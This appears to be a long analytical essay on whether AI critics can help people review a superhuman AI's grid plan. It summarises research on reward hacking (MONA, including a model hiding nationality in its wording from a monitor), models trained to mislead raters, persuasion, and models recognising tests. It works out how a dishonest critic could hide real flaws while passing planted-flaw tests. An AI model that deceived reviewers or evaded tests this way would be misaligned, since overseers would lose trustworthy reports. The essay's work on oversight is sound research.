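Drexler argues that an AI system has reason to preserve itself and gather resources only if its goals are indefinite in scope and duration, whereas the common argument is that almost any goal gives it such a reason. A translation program's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, and greater intelligence wouldn't widen that goal. Long-term schemes would waste resources in such a task, so he expects training for efficiency to suppress them and the planning behind them.

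A task can sound bounded when it isn't. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's remark that a machine told to play the best possible game of chess could use every resource it could reach. "Find every flaw in this plan" has the same problem. "List the flaws you find in an hour on this computer" is better, because getting more resources or running longer wouldn't help with it.

However, efficiency pressure can only remove habits that lower a model's score in training. If a critic briefly considers whether its answer serves some later aim but still gives the same answers in training, its score may hardly change. Drexler's argument is therefore a good reason to think that a bounded task won't create long-term aims, but a weaker reason to think it will remove aims a model already has.

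Drexler also suggests a way to reward advice without rewarding manipulation. Suppose a critic recommends a repair worth 10 points to the country. The government would act on a measured report 60% of the time and on an alarming one 90% of the time. A critic rewarded for results expects 6 points from the measured report and 9 from the alarming one, so it has a reason to write the alarming one. If its reward is instead the value of the repair *given that the government carries it out*, both reports earn 10. The critic then has no reason to influence the decision, because the chance of acceptance doesn't affect its reward.

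Someone still has to estimate what would have happened if the government had followed the advice it ignored. Drexler adds that competition may reward suppliers whose advice is seductive, even if neutral advice is technically possible.

### Training that rewards only approved steps

A critic that works in several steps can use an early step to make a later one easier. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. A reward hack is behaviour that earns a system a high reward but that its designers wouldn't want, and a multi-step hack requires at least two steps together.

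Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it judges each action by its own reward plus later ones:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later rewards. It judges an action by

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out.

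Suppose a critic first chooses the conditions for testing the relays, then predicts what the grid will do under each. The grid's behavior is easier to predict on mild evenings, so the critic can raise its prediction score by choosing them.

| Conditions chosen | Reward for the choice, including approval | Reward for the predictions | Total under ordinary training (γ = 1) | What MONA counts for the choice |
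|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the list of easy conditions, whereas MONA favours the thorough list. If the overseer couldn't tell the lists apart and gave both 0.9, MONA would favour neither. That would still be better than ordinary training, because it wouldn't push the critic towards easy tests.

Farquhar and colleagues found much the same with a language model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward if its tests were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA its measured score was lower and its programs were better. The researchers had told the model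 at the start to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this instruction affected learning in subtle ways.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its choice of words. It summarised a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, and raised doubts about the same finances when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

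The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In one variant of the loan test, a frozen model finished each case and the researchers used the resulting score as the approval. The model in training learned to sway the frozen one through the tone of its summaries. So the overseer has to reward steps that look useful in advance, which limits the system to steps the overseer can understand. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, and doubt that MONA could have learned move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top Go players before they recognised it as brilliant. They also advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because those systems still posed limited risks.

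A more basic limit for plan review is that MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacks, and a false report that the relay settings are safe takes only one step. MONA also leaves the critic with an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. The government could hand approval to a more capable AI system, but then it would need a reason to trust that system.

### Aims that narrow training may not remove

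Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA only removes a reward for multi-step hacks. A model whose earlier training inclined it towards such hacks may keep attempting them. This matters for most critics that a government could buy, because a narrow prompt restricts only how a general model is used. The model keeps everything it learned before, including any aims.

Training a model on one narrow task can also lead to harmful behaviour on many subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. So a company that trained its critic on relay questions with a badly designed reward might change how the critic behaves on other subjects, and tests confined to relays wouldn't reveal the change. This may do little harm if the critic only ever reports line currents. It would matter much more if the government later used the critic to judge whole plans because of its good record on relays.

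In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to avoid creating such aims. They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and almost no way to act except by reporting probabilities.

The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that explain the available observations, favoring those that are short and fit well. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. It keeps nothing from one question to the next. Given the world model, each question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. It would also treat the planner's statement that a relay waits two seconds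 as something the planner said, which may or may not be true.

Suppose two theories fit the grid data equally well. One implies a 30% chance that the relay settings will cause a blackout, and the other implies no chance. The Scientist AI would average them and report 15%. A model trained in the usual way could settle on the second theory and report zero. If the government accepts a risk of at most 1%, it would reject the plan based on the 15% estimate but approve it based on the estimate of zero.

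Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained only to predict accurately isn't goal-directed, but that one trained to give double weight to one kind of case has a preference. This suggests that the government should express its caution through the 1% limit rather than by skewing the critic's estimates. To stop a forecast from influencing the event it describes, Bengio and colleagues would also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect.

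The guarantee of a single correct answer applies only to the ideal system, which a real neural network would approximate. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to that ideal. But they acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. In the short term, they plan to finetune an existing model instead, which offers weaker assurance because the model keeps what it learned in earlier training. They also say that a system guarding another must be at least as capable as the one it guards. The engineers would then have to trust that training had brought a system they can't easily assess close to the ideal.

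### Soares's dilemma

A critic can answer "Is this plan safe?" in one word, but to answer correctly it needs to know about relays, winter weather, hospitals and tired repair crews. Drexler argues that broad knowledge can be harmless if the task stays bounded. A good translator, for example, needs to know about chemistry, sport and human motives, but only turns one text into another. Judging a plan's safety differs from translation because predicting the plan's consequences requires much of the knowledge a critic would need to recognize when a lie would benefit it.

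Nate Soares of MIRI raised this kind of objection in July 2022, replying to an imagined version of Drexler who proposes dividing AI into separate services. He warned that he might be misrepresenting the real Drexler. Soares expected the division either to "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", leaving the services too weak to matter, or to put enough general intelligence into one service to bring back the whole alignment problem.

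This rests on what he calls the sharp left turn, when a system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training but its alignment doesn't. He compares it to the way human knowledge began to accumulate in culture rather than in genes, and doubts that further training could correct the new system quickly enough. He applies similar reasoning to a system trained to report what another system knows. Either the reporter falls behind and can no longer understand the other system's concepts, or it keeps up and people have to find a way to keep it honest.

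Drexler has replied that his argument about collusion never assumed limited intelligence. Dalrymple agrees that his scheme contains one very capable part, which searches for engineering solutions, and he relies on formal specifications and proofs to direct it. Both accept that some component will be powerful but deny that this makes the whole alignment problem unavoidable.

The other half of the dilemma depends on what a system must do to matter. Soares means systems that could help humanity before more general ones end the world, and he expects the general ones to come first. A critic of the grid plan needs far less ability to matter. A program that can do almost nothing except calculate line currents could still find the cold evening. Narrow systems can also be superhuman. Bengio and colleagues note that about a page of code can state the rules of Go, and that AlphaGo learned superhuman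 play from games generated with such rules. Much of the relay problem also follows known physical laws, but forecasting demand in 2045 doesn't. The dilemma is therefore much more serious for a verdict on the whole plan than for the calculations behind it.

### Yudkowsky's single designer

Yudkowsky preferred a single AI designer with an alarm that goes off if it thinks about minds, which in effect narrows the planner instead of the critics. In his example, the system designs molecular machines for one purpose, and its builders also try to make it accept correction. He thought this was safer than using critics to look for deception, but he still expected it to fail.

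When the alarm goes off, he would abandon the whole line of research. Deleting the thought that triggered it and continuing would only select for thoughts that don't trigger it, and he expects one to get through by about the twentieth.

A commenter asked how anyone could know that the necessary technology can be designed without thinking about minds. The question is fair for the grid, because demand depends on when people turn on their heaters, the switching order depends on what crews do when tired, and a safe design has to allow for sabotage. The government could give the designer fixed demand curves and error rates in place of people, but somebody has to produce those numbers and judge whether they cover the dangerous cases.

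The alarm is also a checker, which has to detect when a network's thoughts are about minds, and Yudkowsky himself describes its view of the system as imperfect. Even so, critics that only calculate currents could find the cascade without assessing whether the planner is honest.

### Who vouches for 10,000 small questions

The government could try to keep every critic's task narrow by dividing the plan into 10,000 questions, each about four pages long. Researchers call this problem factorisation. A critic that sees only one substation can't tell whether a false answer would help cause a blackout, so it would struggle to lie selectively. But it would also miss failures that cascade between substations, just as engineers do when they check the relay settings one at a time.

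Asking about combinations doesn't fully solve this, because the 600 relay settings form 179,700 pairs and about 36 million groups of three, and the dangerous combination may involve many more settings. Dividing the evaluation into narrow tasks therefore moves most of the trust from the critics to whoever chooses the questions and combines the answers, since both jobs require a view of the whole plan. If the planner does these jobs, it can protect a bad plan by leaving out a question.

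Drexler answers that design work already divides naturally into separate tasks. The AI design service he sketches turns a client's wishes into informal concepts, then into technical specifications, and then generates and tests candidate designs. He notes that human engineers organise their work in the same general way, and that a single opaque system would still have to do all these jobs. *Role Architectures* adds that general models can help to design the division of labour. That saves effort, but it adds the model to the trusted base.

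Experience with older grids is a good guide to the divisions between parts that engineers know about. A superhuman plan may be valuable because it uses connections across those divisions, and its worst flaws may lie in those connections.

The reviewer is in a much better position when people can check that a set of narrow questions covers every case. If one question covers evenings below −10°C and another covers evenings at −10°C or above, no temperature is missing. Nobody can confirm in the same way that a list of "all the ways the grid could fail" is complete. The government could have separate critics propose missing questions, which would improve the list but not prove it complete.

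### Rewards for invented and trivial faults

A narrow task can still reward the wrong behavior. If a critic earns one point for each fault that engineers confirm, it earns more by reporting 30 misprints than by reporting one fault that could cause a blackout. If there is no penalty for rejected claims and engineers wrongly confirm 5% of invented faults, a critic that invents 200 faults earns ten points on average.

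A penalty for rejected claims discourages guessing. Suppose a confirmed fault earns *v* points, a rejected one costs *c*, and the critic thinks engineers will confirm its claim with probability *p*. Reporting pays when

*pv* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

With *v* and *c* both equal to 1, the critic should report a fault only if it estimates that engineers are more likely than not to confirm it. It would then not report a possible blackout with a 5% chance of confirmation, which the government would want to know about. Raising *v* to 100 for blackouts fixes this, because the critic then gains on average by reporting any blackout with more than about a 1% chance of confirmation. But if engineers wrongly confirm 2% of invented blackouts, the critic also gains on average by inventing them.

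Higher rewards for serious faults therefore work only if engineers can reliably tell real faults from false ones, which is another reason to accept only faults they can test. The government could also give a single reward for all claims that describe the same fault, so that a critic can't collect 600 rewards by splitting one cascade into 600 reports.

A critic that also proposes repairs could cheat in another way, by recommending a change that creates a new fault and later collecting a reward for finding it. This takes two steps, so MONA would remove the incentive, provided that whoever approves the repair doesn't reward the critic for how many faults turn up afterwards.

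## How people use AI help when they review

Better rewards can make a critic's report more accurate, but a person still has to read the report and decide. The engineers don't have to trust the critic if its report helps them see for themselves why the relay settings are dangerous. But if they approve the plan mainly because the report sounds competent, the regress argument applies in full. Researchers can test which of these tends to happen.

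### A test for whether help works

AI help improves a reviewer's judgement if the reviewer approves more of the good plans and rejects more of the bad ones. Otherwise it may only have changed how readily the reviewer approves plans, or how sure the reviewer feels. The made-up numbers below describe an engineer who reviews 100 sound plans and 100 harmful ones, first alone and then with each of four critics.

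| Made-up example | Sound plans approved | Harmful plans approved | Average confidence | Right decisions if one plan in ten is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 70% | 40% | 60% | 69% |
| Critic A | 85% | 15% | 75% | 85% |
| Critic B | 90% | 60% | 90% | 85% |
| Critic C | 50% | 20% | 75% | 53% |
| Critic D | 70% | 40% | 90% | 69% |

Only critic A passes the test. Critic B makes the engineer more willing to approve any plan, critic C makes her more suspicious of every plan, and critic D changes only her confidence. Critic C might still be worth having if a harmful plan would be a disaster. When one plan in ten is harmful, about 4% of the plans she approves with critic C's help are harmful, compared with 6% when she works alone, but with critic C she rejects half the sound plans.

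The last column shows how a single accuracy figure can mislead. The engineer makes the right decision 85% of the time with either critic, but she approves four times as many harmful plans with B as with A. If she approved every plan without reading it, she would be right 90% of the time. Researchers should therefore report the two approval rates separately, or at least compare their reviewers with someone who always agrees with the AI.

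### Critiques that help people find flaws

An early experiment gave encouraging results. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles, then asked paid labellers to list as many faults as they could in each summary. Half the labellers also saw up to eight critiques by the model, each with the model's own score for how helpful it was. Some summaries came from the same model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to notice.

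Labellers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more faults. They found the deliberate flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labellers without help. They edited only 15% of the critiques they used, so they may have been accepting whatever the model suggested. As a check, the people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each listed fault was real. These writers accepted 71% of the faults from assisted labellers and 73% of those from unassisted labellers, so the extra faults were about as likely to be real as the others.

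This is good evidence that critiques help people reject bad work, but their effect on good work is less clear. Labellers with assistance found fault with 78% of the model's ordinary summaries, compared with 54% without it, and gave them an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Many of those summaries probably deserved the lower mark, but we can't tell from the experiment how often a critique led someone to mark down a summary with nothing wrong with it.

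Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognize a poor answer with how well they could state what was wrong with it. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities narrowed as models grew. A critic that lists no faults may therefore have information about a flaw that it doesn't state, even if it isn't being deceptive.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried the same idea on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors put subtle bugs into some of the programs. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own reviews, spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On programs with naturally occurring bugs,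 contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues therefore also tried teams, in which a contractor could delete, edit or add to the comments in the model's critique. The teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer, though still more than people working without the model.

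Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. They helped mainly by filtering out false claims, which does not catch flaws the critic missed. If CriticGPT had missed the relay flaw, a contractor who mostly edited its report would probably have missed it too.

The critic was also useful on work that a person had already approved. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor read the critique and rechecked the answer, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% were marked down as much. Part of the difference may arise because the critic picked out worse answers, but that would also help a reviewer with limited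 time.

### When people defer to the AI

More recent experiments are less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone first, then again after questioning a chatbot. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the chatbot was right on exactly three of the four. Talking to it raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with it.

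Half of them had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. When the chatbot was wrong, this group was right more often than the other, and the researchers found no matching drop in accuracy when the chatbot was right. This result comes closer to passing the test than any other in the two studies. But the comparison was exploratory, and the groups' final scores of 73% and 69% didn't establish an overall benefit. The group that read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for its answers.

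The second study gave people more time and let them use outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. The list may not have been very good, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

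More worryingly, people were surer of GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This held even for participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. An engineer who confirms twenty line capacities in a critic's report could likewise become too confident in the whole report, even though accurate capacities are very weak evidence that the critic considered the cold evening.

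Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much. Still, the government could easily have some engineers write down where they expect the plan to fail before they open the critic's report.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The reanalysis suggests that many participants succeeded by relying on their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy is sensible, but it depends on people knowing things that the AI doesn't.

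A review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarise, supports the same conclusion. It covered 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 didn't show this overall loss. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as is the case when a person reviews a superhuman plan.

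Making people approve each step doesn't guarantee that they check it. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps researchers write literature reviews and pauses at set points until a person accepts its work. After trying it briefly, 22 of 63 users (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without any further human checking. This was a survey answer, so it doesn't show what they would do with a summary that was wrong. The paper cites Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overreliance with interfaces that made people think about the advice before accepting it.

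### Answers trained to win approval

The AI systems in those experiments had not learned to exploit the particular people judging them. Training can teach a system to do that without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with rewards that imitated human approval, then compared how well people judged the models' outputs before and after training.

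Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows the share of *wrong* outputs that they accepted as right.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
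|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Answers that people would judge correct | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions | Replies that chatbot users would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely made the outputs more correct. On the passage questions, the model became better at inventing or selecting evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which means the problem was the reward rather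 than reinforcement learning itself.

These models were small and the time limits were short, so the percentages may not hold for a careful review of a frontier model's work. The models also gave answers rather than critiques. But developers can train critics in much the same way. CriticGPT, for example, learned from contractors' ratings of its critiques. A critic trained this way could learn to write critiques that raters find convincing.

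CriticGPT had some protection because, for most of its training data, the contractors rated critiques of programs in which they had just inserted bugs, so they knew what a good critique should mention. When McAleese and colleagues left those programs out of the training, the resulting critics did much worse in automated evaluations. Engineers who rate critiques of the relay settings would have this protection only for flaws they had planted.

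### Whether a critic that explains can also mislead

To be useful, a critic has to convince engineers that a fault they didn't expect is real. The same skill might let it convince them that a real fault is harmless. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive recent models are in four experiments with 6,923 people.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Ordinary people acting as persuaders shifted opinions by about 5 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, elite debaters, including four world champions, by about 8, and the AI systems by about 14. Debaters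 who returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them shifted opinions by nearly 10 points.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims a persuader made predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were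 inaccurate. Earlier experiments summarised in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also found that factual detail is a major source of AI persuasion, though they disagree about how much tailoring messages to the individual helps.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned AI systems could persuade the people who audit them, but they didn't test this. Their participants gave opinions on policies, which can't be marked right or wrong, or decided what to do with £1. They weren't asked to find errors, and no second AI system argued the other side. The study therefore doesn't show that an AI critic could talk engineers into approving dangerous relay settings. Engineers who can run their own calculations should also be harder to mislead.

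The experiment does give a reason not to let a critic argue its case at length. The government could limit each of the critic's reports to one fault and the figures needed to confirm it, and have engineers check those figures before they discuss the fault with the critic. The limit might also remove useful explanation, since people who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. The AI's effect on opinions fell from about 13 points to 2 after five to ten months, but this gives the government little protection, because a reviewer could sign the approval before the effect fades.

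### From short questions to a 40,000-page plan

The experiments on reviewing all used short tasks, and most used questions with known answers so that researchers could score the reviewers. The grid review would last months and involve trained engineers, simulators and repeated calculations. More time and better tools may well reduce deference, but extra time alone may not be enough, because 20 minutes of research made people surer of wrong answers.

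Outside experiments, reviewers also often lack material that an experiment would give them. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of 24 automated research systems came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. The government could avoid this problem by requiring such records from the planner and its critics.

The successful results apply best when a critic points to a specific fault. A labeller could compare a critique with the original passage, and a programmer could look at the line CriticGPT quoted. But McAleese and colleagues used short programs. They didn't study bugs spread across many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain, and the relay flaw is spread across 600 settings.

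The results on deference apply most directly when a critic reports no faults. The engineers already know the planner's answer, because submitting the plan amounts to claiming that it works. Recchia and colleagues warn that knowing or guessing an AI system's answer can bias reviewers before any method of oversight begins. They add that reviewers may expect a system to be competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it. A government that commissioned a superhuman planner would expect this from the start.

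Nobody can apply the two-rate test directly to superhuman plans, because it requires knowing which plans are harmful. But the government can apply it to older grid plans whose faults engineers now understand. If engineers approve more of the bad older plans with a critic's help than without it, that is a strong reason not to use the critic on the new plan. A pass is weaker evidence in the critic's favor, because engineers can use their own knowledge of an older plan to notice when the critic is wrong, but they don't have that knowledge for the relay settings.

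## Testing checkers on cases with known answers

Engineers can also test a critic by itself. They take a grid plan that has worked for decades, change a relay delay so that a simulator shows a cascading failure, and give the critic the altered plan without mentioning the change. After repeating this with enough planted flaws, they know how often the critic misses one, without having to look inside it or follow its reasoning. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence about an expert. The critic's record would give the reviewer a reason to rely on it that they don't have for relying on the planner.

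### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose a critic finds the planted flaw in every one of 300 harmful plans. If its true miss rate is *m* and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰.

A critic that misses 1% of flaws has about a 4.9% chance of catching every flaw in 300 tests, and a critic that misses more has a smaller chance. If a critic catches all 300, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. When a critic misses nothing, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so 30 tests give a limit of about 10% and 3,000 give about 0.1%. Three misses in 300 tests would raise the limit to about 2.6%.

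The tests have to be independent. If engineers make the 300 plans by planting ten kinds of flaw in 30 places each, and the critic catches either every flaw of a given kind or none, they have run only ten tests, and the upper limit on the critic's miss rate is about 26%. Picking a critic by its score also weakens the result. If a government tries 100 critics that each miss 2% of flaws, there is about a 21% chance that at least one catches every flaw in 300 tests. The government should therefore retest the winner on new plans.

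Engineers can also plant flaws in the plan they are reviewing. Suppose they plant 50, and the critic reports 45 of them along with 18 of the planner's own. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the critic has also found about 90% of the planner's flaws, so about two remain undetected.

### Measured error rates

Engineers need to test a critic on sound plans as well as flawed ones, because a critic that rejected every plan would never miss a flaw. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how often checkers accepted failed runs and rejected successful ones. The checkers look at screenshots and other records to decide whether an AI agent succeeded at a web browser task, such as booking a table. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside contractors labelled another 106.

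| Checker and underlying model | Failed runs it passed (first set / second set) | Successful runs it rejected (first set / second set) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

Giving the two older checkers a newer model reduced their misses but made them reject more successful runs. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier missed 1% of failures in the first set and 8% in the second. The second set is probably the fairer test, because the verifier's designers had repeatedly compared new versions with the labels in the first. The 1% is also imprecise, because even if all 140 runs in the first set had been failures and the verifier had passed only one, its true miss rate could still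 be above 3%.

The "known" answers were not certain either. When the contractors saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed about one in six of their verdicts, nearly always because it had identified a failure they had missed. So a checker can be right where the answer key is wrong. But a key corrected with the checker's help is no longer independent evidence of the checker's accuracy.

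### Flaws that nobody knows how to plant

Engineers can plant only flaws they understand, and a superhuman plan may contain others. Suppose a fifth of the planner's serious flaws are ones no engineer could have written. A critic that misses 1% of the ordinary flaws and half of the others will miss about 11% overall, but its miss rate in tests with planted flaws will be only 1%.

Another AI system could write harder-to-find flaws for the tests. Engineers wouldn't have to trust it completely, since they could run each altered plan through a simulator to confirm that the plan fails. But they couldn't tell whether the system had written the hardest-to-find flaws it could, or whether the real planner's flaws would be even harder to find.

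A method called sandwiching uses reviewers with less expertise instead of harder flaws. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer, then ask people who know less to answer them with help from an AI system. For the grid, general electrical engineers might review old relay plans with a critic, while relay specialists who know where the flaws are grade their answers. If the general engineers judge 55% of the plans correctly alone and 75% with the critic, and the specialists judge 95% correctly, the critic has closed half the gap between the two groups. The experiments by Bowman and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues described earlier broadly follow this method.

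Sandwiching lets researchers test now whether an oversight method helps people judge work beyond their own knowledge. The result may not carry over to superhuman plans because, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, the AI system may already have learned from experts' work on similar questions.

### Critics that recognise a test

Engineers also learn little from a test if the critic can recognize it as a test and behaves differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The paper reports each model's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher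 score than a randomly chosen real case, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best in its family.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores don't show how often a model would consider this unprompted or act on its answer. They do cite cases of models raising the question themselves. Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in its tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning being tested in 20% of cases to 80% over its training. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

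Reading a critic's output for signs of suspicion won't reliably show whether it has noticed a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that a simple detector could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of all six models examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it had noticed a test. The detector may have picked up the difference in style between benchmark questions and ordinary conversation, rather than a belief about being tested. But when the researchers pushed the internal activity of three models towards the "test" side, the models' responses showed more signs of such a belief. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being evaluated.

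A dishonest critic needn't recognise every test to get a good score. It can hide flaws only when it is almost sure that the plan is real, and report them otherwise. Suppose the scores it uses to tell tests from real plans form two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.89. If it mistakes only 1% of tests for real plans, it can still identify about 28% of real plans, so it would hide 1% of planted flaws and about 28% of real ones. With an AUROC of 0.76, it would hide about 9% of real flaws.

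Engineers usually try to make tests more realistic so that the critic has trouble telling them from real work, but they can also make the real work look more like a test. They could remove names and dates from every plan and mix the real one with a hundred altered copies. Planting flaws in the real plan also helps, although the critic may notice that engineers wrote those flaws and a machine wrote the others.

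### Who guards the guardians

Economists have studied how secret tests affect people who would rather not do the work being tested. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes its title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to guard a wife because nobody could trust the guards. Guarding them would take a second set of guards, who would need a third, and so on. Hurwicz noted that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", but he thought everyday experience was less bleak because many societies enforce their rules fairly well. Some enforcement is mechanical, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit, and a proof checker plays a similar role for plans. Hurwicz also relied on people he called intervenors, who have the power to correct lower guardians and are honest enough to use it.

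*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010), a draft of a 2012 article with the same title, proposed a contract that doesn't need an honest monitor. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to count the till every night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for either report, Bob can make that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. He has to count to know which report will earn his wage. American airports do something similar when they add images of bombs to inspectors' X-ray screens.

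In the formal model, a monitor called Robinson checks whether Friday is working, and their employer sometimes secretly tells Friday to shirk. Suppose checking takes Robinson $1 worth of effort, and let μ be the probability that the employer tells Friday to work. The employer pays Robinson $1/μ for correctly reporting work and $1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking. If Robinson checks, he earns $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting his effort. He also averages $1 if he always gives the same report without checking, so any higher pay makes checking the better choice. If only one day in 100 is a test, the payments must be about $1.01 on ordinary days and $100 on test days, and the test-day payment grows without limit as tests get rarer.

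Several of Rahman's assumptions fail for AI critics:

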